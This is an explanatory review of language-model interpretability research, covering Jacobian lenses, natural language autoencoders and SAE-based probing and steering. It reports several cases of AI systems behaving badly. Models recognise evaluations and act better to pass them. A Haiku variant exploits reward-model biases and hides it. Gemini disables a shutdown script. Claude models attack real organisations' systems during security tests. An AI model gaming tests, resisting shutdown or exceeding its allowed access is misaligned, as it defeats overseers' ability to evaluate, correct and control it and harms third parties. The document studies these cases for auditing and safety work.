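On a question about legs, strengthening "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. This doesn't happen in most other texts, so averaging over many prompts largely removes that effect and leaves the tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point. On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* found "spiders" at layer 21 and at the top of the list from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before the logit lens showed it.

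### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word can appear in the list without affecting the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by changing the model's activations. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction at each layer, given by its row of W_U Jₗ. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

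They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Such a swap might also work because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction, so that swapping it for "ant" brings in some "6" directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, at different depths. If the middle step had worked only by carrying part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth.

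Swaps are less reliable when the same swap has to work for many questions. Replacing one concept with another of its kind, such as France with China, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, swapping gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number tokens poorly match how it represents them.

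### A tenth of the variance

Typically, only about 25 of the J-lens's directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from that many directions and measured the variance explained, the standard used for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It was never more than 10% at any layer. The limit on the number of directions matters because the vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so an unrestricted mixture might rebuild almost anything.

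The small share of variance that the lens directions capture is unusually important for what the model can report. The researchers split the average activation for a concept into the part that the lens directions could rebuild, a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled the two parts to the same size and used each to try to change which item the model reported having thought of. The lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. Unexplained variance is therefore a poor guide to how useful the lens is for this purpose.

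In another experiment, researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. So the model also represents the language in some form that the lens misses and the swap doesn't change, and it uses that form to write.

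### Noisy layers and single tokens

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens mostly returns noise. This could mean that the early layers contain nothing that corresponds to words, or that the averaged derivatives are inaccurate after passing back through so many layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. The R-lens differs from the J-lens only in treating some nonlinear steps as fixed when calculating the derivatives, which reduces the build-up of errors. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 14. The layer 2 reading may only reflect an association with the word. But in most of the models tested, removing the R-lens directions hurt the answers more than removing the J-lens directions, which is evidence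 that the R-lens better identifies what the models use to answer.

Anthropic combined this change with several others in the J++ lens, which it announced in October 2026. Some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives that distort the average. The J++ lens therefore sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight the Jacobians. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The method also filters out spurious words. It still produces one matrix per layer. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens showed the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Anthropic calls this work preliminary.

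None of these changes removes the restriction to single tokens. Many concepts need several tokens, and a single token can be ambiguous. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes an extension that generates candidate phrases, computes a direction for each from its text and compares those directions with the activation. The method can identify only phrases it has generated.

### Replications on open models

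Anthropic asked outside experts to respond to the work and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives a useful but imperfect view of it.

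Nanda and two collaborators had also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, with mixed results:

- The lens showed the correct spelling of misspelled words, and English words for concepts in foreign-language prompts. Both worked clearly.
- Changing what the model reported having thought of worked, but weakly.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests experimenter error or a less capable model as possible reasons.
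- On questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the middle step had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more.

The last result is the most important because the depth comparison on Claude ruled out the less interesting explanation of the swaps. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. France and Paris, for example, may be so closely related that the model can get from one to the other without a separate step. The central claim is therefore well supported on Claude but only partly confirmed elsewhere.

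Nanda also notes that versions of the lens that count only the effect on the next token do little better than the logit lens in Anthropic's numerical tests. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from counting effects on later tokens, and less from correcting for how directions change between layers. Gurnee and colleagues did find the next-token version more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers, a difference these tests would not detect.

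The evidence from smaller models depends heavily on the test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, pushing the activations along a word's direction about halfway through the model made that word the top candidate for 92% to 100% of the words tested. For Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth but 98.7% at a later layer. This is the easiest test for the lens to pass, since each direction is defined by its effect on that word. The result shows that the calculation works on small models, but not that the models use these directions for reasoning.

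Tests of unspoken concepts give weaker results. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens in the middle layers of a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but neither lens found much when tested on planned rhymes or on concepts that a passage only hinted at. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with size, up to a model with 284 billion parameters. When Claude models were told to keep a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept also tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models.

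On the smallest models, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, the method it was meant to improve on. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared how highly each ranked the token the model was about to output. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This test favours the logit lens, which is designed to show the next token and works unusually well on GPT-2, and it provides little evidence about unspoken concepts. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which the test's bias doesn't easily explain, because the J-lens's average includes effects on later tokens. Leaving out the first tokens of each text improved its rankings in early layers up to 20-fold, so a few extreme activations may have distorted much of the average.

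If a small model can't do the reasoning, it may have no "spider" step to find, and a blank readout would be correct. This is a problem for the usual practice of validating techniques on small models first, since results from GPT-2 alone might have led researchers to drop the J-lens.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE describes an activation as a mixture of latents that someone then has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of rebuilding the activation but put English text in the middle. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers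 up to the one being studied, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. The training goal is to minimise

E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is an activation scaled to length 1, V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor.

NLAs are trained in two stages. The verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. In the first stage, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers. After this stage, NLAs typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

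In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor can best rebuild the activation. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty stops the verbaliser drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance, about the same as many SAEs. The comparison is loose, though, because scaling every activation to length 1 removes one source of error.

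This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced accuracy only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the text.

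### Three Claude models

The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the text. Scores on five such tests improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the Opus score rose from 83% to 86%.

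The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the other two throughout training, yet scored highest on four of the five tests. The three NLAs had different amounts of training and the models themselves differ, so this result doesn't show that the method works better on larger models. It does show again that explained variance is a poor way to rank readouts of different models.

The most useful results came from specific investigations, each of which the researchers checked by another method. One looked at why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

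In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used its own answer. An attribution graph also showed that features for an answer ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and outweighed the features for the tool's result.

The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a steering vector, which allows a further check. The researchers took a description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break of the couplet that Haiku 3.5 had planned to end with "rabbit", and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and steered with the difference. "Rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the usual endings, but the steering succeeded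 only about half the time, and some lines were odd. Replacing the activation instead of steering it had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may explain the difference.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and NLAs can detect signs of this recognition that don't appear in the model's answers. The researchers looked at NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses fell or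 stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. These checks support comparing the percentages between tests, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the variant of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to please a scoring system with known biases. The model had learned about the biases from invented documents, including a fictitious Oxford study, and then learned to exploit them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

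Agents could find the cause with only an NLA and the ability to talk to the model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and this appeared in the NLA's descriptions as a known bias of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining data, because those agents soon found the invented documents anyway.

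The NLA's training data did not include the invented documents, but its two networks started as copies of a model trained on them. The verbaliser could therefore have produced the Oxford study from what it had learned in that training, with only a hint from the activation. This matters a great deal for the claim that that particular activation represented the study, though it hardly matters to someone trying to uncover information hidden in a model. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through this model's layers, the depth used for the other tests, mentioned specific biases but not the reward model behind them.

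### Invented details and cost

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For a passage about Korean history, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a historical source the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and statements that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

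Descriptions may contain false statements partly because those statements can still help the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes how training favours a description when the reconstructor can use it to reduce the error. If the verbaliser tends to name the same chronicle whenever a text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that the name means "Korean history". Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements in a given description were false. People most want to know what the model suspects or intends, but they can't check statements about that against the text, as they can with statements about the text itself.

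NLAs also require a lot of compute. The second stage of training an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. Reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens of description, and the researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

The Jacobian lens takes far less compute. In Gurnee and colleagues' own tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand. Nanda's group calculated a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 chips. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a lens calculated from a single prompt showed the broad differences between early and late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. Once the lens has been calculated, reading an activation takes only a couple of matrix multiplications.

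Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for open models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (instagraham, 2026), the released ones cover Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a much smaller model, such as GPT-2 small, would raise a problem that the J-lens does not have. If the descriptions were bad, researchers couldn't easily tell whether the activations contained little information or the copy was too weak to describe them.

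### Does a readout explain the mechanism?

Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that connects them, and says the J-lens does the first. When Claude Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top lens result is 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This is good evidence that the model works through the sum in that order, but it doesn't show how the model adds 4 to 17. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku did show part of how that model adds, with separate paths for the size of the answer and its last digit.

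The lens also shows only some of the model's variables. According to Ostrow and Qian's *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), it favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay similar across token positions and are consistent across contexts. The theory held in a toy transformer. The lens could therefore miss a variable that is essential to an answer if the model uses it only once, in one place.

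Nanda's group found one possible exception in Qwen 3.6 27B. Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. On a line of poetry, "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards, but it is unclear whether the right genre usually follows in other contexts. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. If this holds up, the lens was showing a step the model was about to carry out, not just a stored result. The evidence is preliminary, and steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept.

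Natural language autoencoders can describe a process in full sentences, which makes it easier to mistake a description for an explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, yet linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

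A description of an activation can be true without showing what later layers do with that activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates these two questions and tests only whether each statement is true of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model uses. They recommend using NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test, and Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for this too.

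## Have these methods beaten simpler ones on frontier models?

Researchers who want a hypothesis about a model can also read what it wrote, ask it questions or search its training data. These methods take little effort and work on models of any size, so they are the baselines an interpretability technique has to beat.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured its progress mainly by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations from a few latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team called this a tactical error. SAEs ran on frontier models without failures, but nobody could say what a lower reconstruction error would let people do. The team learned far more once it tested SAEs on a specific task and compared them with other methods.

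### Why a convincing explanation can lose

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used SAE latents to repair a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. All the nurses in its training data were women and all the professors were men, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the latents it used, picked out the ones about gender by hand and switched them off. The classifier then did much better on male nurses and female professors. But the forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) reports that deleting gendered words from the biographies, which doesn't require an SAE, also did well.

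People also check explanations differently from detectors. Suppose a latent is active on 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the prompts that activate it are harmful, so someone who reads them will reasonably label it "harmful requests". But a filter built on that latent would let 300 harmful prompts through. Feature absorption causes latents to miss cases in this way. A linear probe trains on labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts, so its training corrects for the cases it misses.

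Finally, an SAE throws away part of each activation, and the task may depend on that part. A probe can use the whole activation.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAE-based probes for detecting harmful intent, using Gemma 2 9B. They had good reason to expect these probes to do better than ordinary ones. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples and then fail on unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to a few interpretable latents should have less opportunity to do this. The unfamiliar prompts in the test were new kinds of jailbreak, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply.

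The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Restricting the probe to interpretable latents therefore made it generalise less well.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. These probes did worse on the new jailbreaks too, so the SAE must have discarded information about harmful intent. Few other results show as directly that the variance an SAE leaves unexplained matters for a safety task. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

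The baseline was nearly perfect, so the SAEs could at best have tied it. Showing that SAEs help would require a task on which ordinary probes perform poorly.

### 113 harder tests

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They made the tasks difficult by supplying few training examples, making one answer rare, corrupting some labels, or testing on a different kind of text from the training examples.

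They wanted to know whether SAEs add anything to the tools people already have, so they made the comparison as follows.

1. Train several ordinary classifiers on a dataset's activations and pick the one that does best on held-out examples.
2. Add SAE probes to the pool and pick again.
3. Compare the two picks on new test data.

This favors SAEs, since they could be useless on most datasets and still raise the average, as long as the held-out examples showed when to use them. Even so, adding them gave no consistent gain in any of the four conditions. Some of the original datasets leave little room for improvement. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, all scores on one dataset are at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But scores on another range from 0.55 to 0.86, so easy tasks can't fully explain the lack of a consistent gain.

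SAEs at first looked better at three other tasks: finding accidental patterns in a dataset, detecting bad labels, and classifying texts where the evidence is spread over many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues then built simple baselines for these tasks too, and got similar results without SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their findings as "substantially more negative" than those they posted a few months earlier. So a reported advantage for SAEs can disappear when researchers put equal effort into the baseline.

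### Steering against a plain instruction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its sets of 500 concepts came from the descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. Most of the other methods had to learn each concept from artificial examples. For steering, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, answering the request and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

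| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | | |

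Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of written descriptions raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92. So a suitable latent often existed, but the descriptions led to the wrong choice. Even the higher score only about matched that of a classifier that counts words and uses nothing from inside the model.

For steering, telling the model what to write about worked best, and its advantage was larger on the larger model. The SAE scores hardly changed with model size, so the gap probably grew because more capable models follow instructions better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a technique could work as well on a frontier model as on a small one and still fall further behind a simpler baseline.

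However, prompting can't always replace these methods. If a developer suspects that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test, they can't rely on telling the model that the situation is real.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

Defenders of SAEs reply that the tests used them badly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, point out that a latent can respond to a concept without much affecting the output. Choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as good. Tripling the average SAE score on AxBench would give about 0.5, well above the score for difference of means but well below the score for prompting.

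Better SAEs might also help, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs, which reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, were no more useful for probing than older ones.

The more persuasive reply is that SAEs are for finding concepts researchers don't already have in mind. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that all these tests used concepts named in advance. Anyone who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a probe. Someone who doesn't know what to look for has no labels to train on, but can read through the list of candidate concepts an SAE provides.

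Google DeepMind's team came to much the same view. It cites a project on why models make up facts, which found latents that seemed to track whether the model had any information about the person or thing it was asked about. Steering with these latents made the model make up answers about unfamiliar names, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers had not been looking for such a signal, so they could not have trained a probe for it.

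This defence is sound within limits, but discovery is much harder to score than detection. A list of latents can include something interesting and still omit what matters most, and nobody can count the omissions without knowing the right answer. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods did as well as SAEs at finding accidental patterns and bad labels, which are both forms of discovery.

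Individual neurons have been useful in a similar way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons in open models by what activates them and what they output, without labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labels. Using the neurons to steer the models worked about as well as using trained methods. When labels are expensive or a detector is needed quickly, keyword search is a fairer baseline than a trained classifier.

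Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Researchers could not tell this from the model's answers alone, because a model that has lost a fact and one that suppresses it can give the same wrong answer. Neel Nanda had made the same complaint in an interview with Wiblin, saying the field should rename itself "knowledge suppression".

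None of the three negative studies used a model above 9 billion parameters for its main results. A frontier model might have cleaner latents, though its activations are also harder to reconstruct. No one has published a comparison this broad on a frontier model, and the few results from production models come from investigations of particular problems.

### The auditing game

The auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) is the nearest thing to a fair test of discovery. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret goal, which was to get high scores from a biased scoring system. Later work with attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders used the same goal. Four teams had three days to identify the goal, knowing only that something was wrong with the model.

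Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing itself. They had access to both the data and the model's internals, so the result doesn't show which of the two led to their success. The researchers' own follow-up counts somewhat against SAEs, because semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline for finding the relevant training documents.

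Searching the training data was unusually promising in this game because the invented documents described the biases outright. If a goal arose by accident during training, there might be no document that describes it. An outside auditor might also have no access to the data. Natural language autoencoders later proved useful to AI agents auditing without that access.

### Did Sonnet 4.5 know it was being tested?

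Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for test recognition from the model's activations and ran the tests again. The rate rose to roughly 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues.

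Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so the original transcripts gave researchers reason to suspect a problem. But the transcripts could not show what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test, and interpretability helped fill that gap. The usual alternative is to make the tests more realistic, which Nanda and colleagues think will get very difficult as models improve.

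The 8% is best taken as evidence that 0% was too low, not as an estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Steering can change behaviour in ways unrelated to the concept, so some of the bad behaviour could be a side effect. The choice of vector also mattered a good deal. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests at all without making it any more willing to blackmail, one of the behaviours in question.

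In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that a steering vector made from simple prompts did better than the complicated techniques. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them. This is only one problem on one production model, but it agrees with what AxBench found on much smaller models.

### What was the model thinking when it broke in?

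Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases of real misbehaviour, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad. Both steps relied on text, and a method that needs a person to interpret each result probably could not cover so many transcripts.

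Interpretability is more relevant to why the models did it. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment. A transcript can show that a model came across such evidence, but it is harder to tell whether the model took it seriously. Successful concealment might also leave no signs in a transcript. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the interpretability team has put significant work into them.

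A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation is less of an excuse in the case Anthropic examined in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns Claude Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute had asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

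The institute investigated the same behaviour by changing the prompt and rerunning the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). This simple experiment is good evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real. It does not show whether the model believed the prompt, and evidence from the model's activations could help answer that.

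We can't score these investigations as wins or losses for interpretability, because there is no known correct answer to check them against. In the auditing game, the organisers knew the planted goal and could mark each team's answer, but nobody knows for certain what Mythos 5 believed. Internal evidence can at most match or conflict with the written reasoning and with replays like the institute's. It is most valuable when it reveals something the transcript leaves out, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6 and the rigged tool.

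### When reading the reasoning is enough

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind solved a worrying case of model behaviour without using interpretability methods. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown.

Methods that use a model's internals take a lot of resources to apply to Gemini, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The reasoning showed that Gemini was confused because it had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. The researchers then tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority. Gemini always complied, and they ended the project there. Nanda told Wiblin that this was slightly embarrassing for the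 fancy techniques.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning is informative, and sometimes it isn't. Nanda described a study in which models compared two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then answered the same question with the order reversed. Some gave contradictory answers and wrote a plausible argument for each that never mentioned the order. Nanda thinks this sets too high a standard, because safety depends on whether a model could plan something as difficult as sabotage without writing any of it down, which is much harder.

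Reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main baselines, may be getting easier to beat. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An interpretability technique that adds little to the transcript today could therefore add much more on a later model, even if the technique hasn't improved. Prompting, the other main baseline, is getting harder to beat because it becomes more effective as models improve.

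### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now starts from a safety problem. It chooses a task on current models where success would show progress on that problem, then tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's reasoning. It develops complicated methods only if those fail. The team also no longer recommends toy models or GPT-2 small for open-ended exploration, because they are too far from frontier models and researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

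Anthropic followed a year later. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says that the interpretability team's main aim had been to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety either now or within 6 to 18 months. It prioritises detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

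These changes may mean that full reverse engineering failed to scale. Google DeepMind's team comes close to saying so. It writes that it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and that the SAE error "shows no signs of going away". It adds that models compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret, and that modern models work over many steps with outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain. Models built to be interpretable show no sign of becoming efficient enough to use at frontier scale. Nanda had already moved from seeing a small chance of enormous success to seeing a good chance of moderate success, and Wiblin summed up the earlier hope as "probably dead".

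The other reading is that researchers put urgent problems first. The reasons Lindsey gives are mostly about urgency: models have attacked real systems, someone has to explain why, and the models' written reasoning may soon be less help. Google DeepMind similarly says that earlier models did not recognise tests or scheme in ways worth studying, so researchers who wanted to work on such behaviour had to wait until models showed it.

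Both readings are probably right for Google DeepMind, which gives both reasons. For Anthropic, the published reasons support the second reading but don't explain everything, because complete decomposition would have been an obvious tool for the urgent problems if it had been close to working. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the tool that worked best came from two prompts, which is consistent with the field's most ambitious methods not being ready when people needed them.

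Saying that these methods "did not scale" may also blame size too much. Researchers never fully explained small models either, or even the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Many of the problems Google DeepMind lists, such as SAE error and compensation for damaged parts, were already present at that size.

Critics of the new approach think it could make the failure permanent. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favors work that outperforms them, whether or not it produces any understanding. A comment on Google DeepMind's announcement argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years.

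Nanda and colleagues reply that a test can assess understanding, as the auditing game did, and that researchers without such a test easily fool themselves. The history of SAE probing supports the second point, but Lindsey's own methods are a partial exception. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way, and that the Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They think this freedom suits a team that is first to see inside each new frontier model, and they recommend more structure for everyone else.

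Google DeepMind's team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and argues that the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good elsewhere. The team does not say that the goal is impossible or that others should stop pursuing it. Goodfire and OpenAI are still pursuing versions of it through their work on neurons and sparse circuits, respectively.
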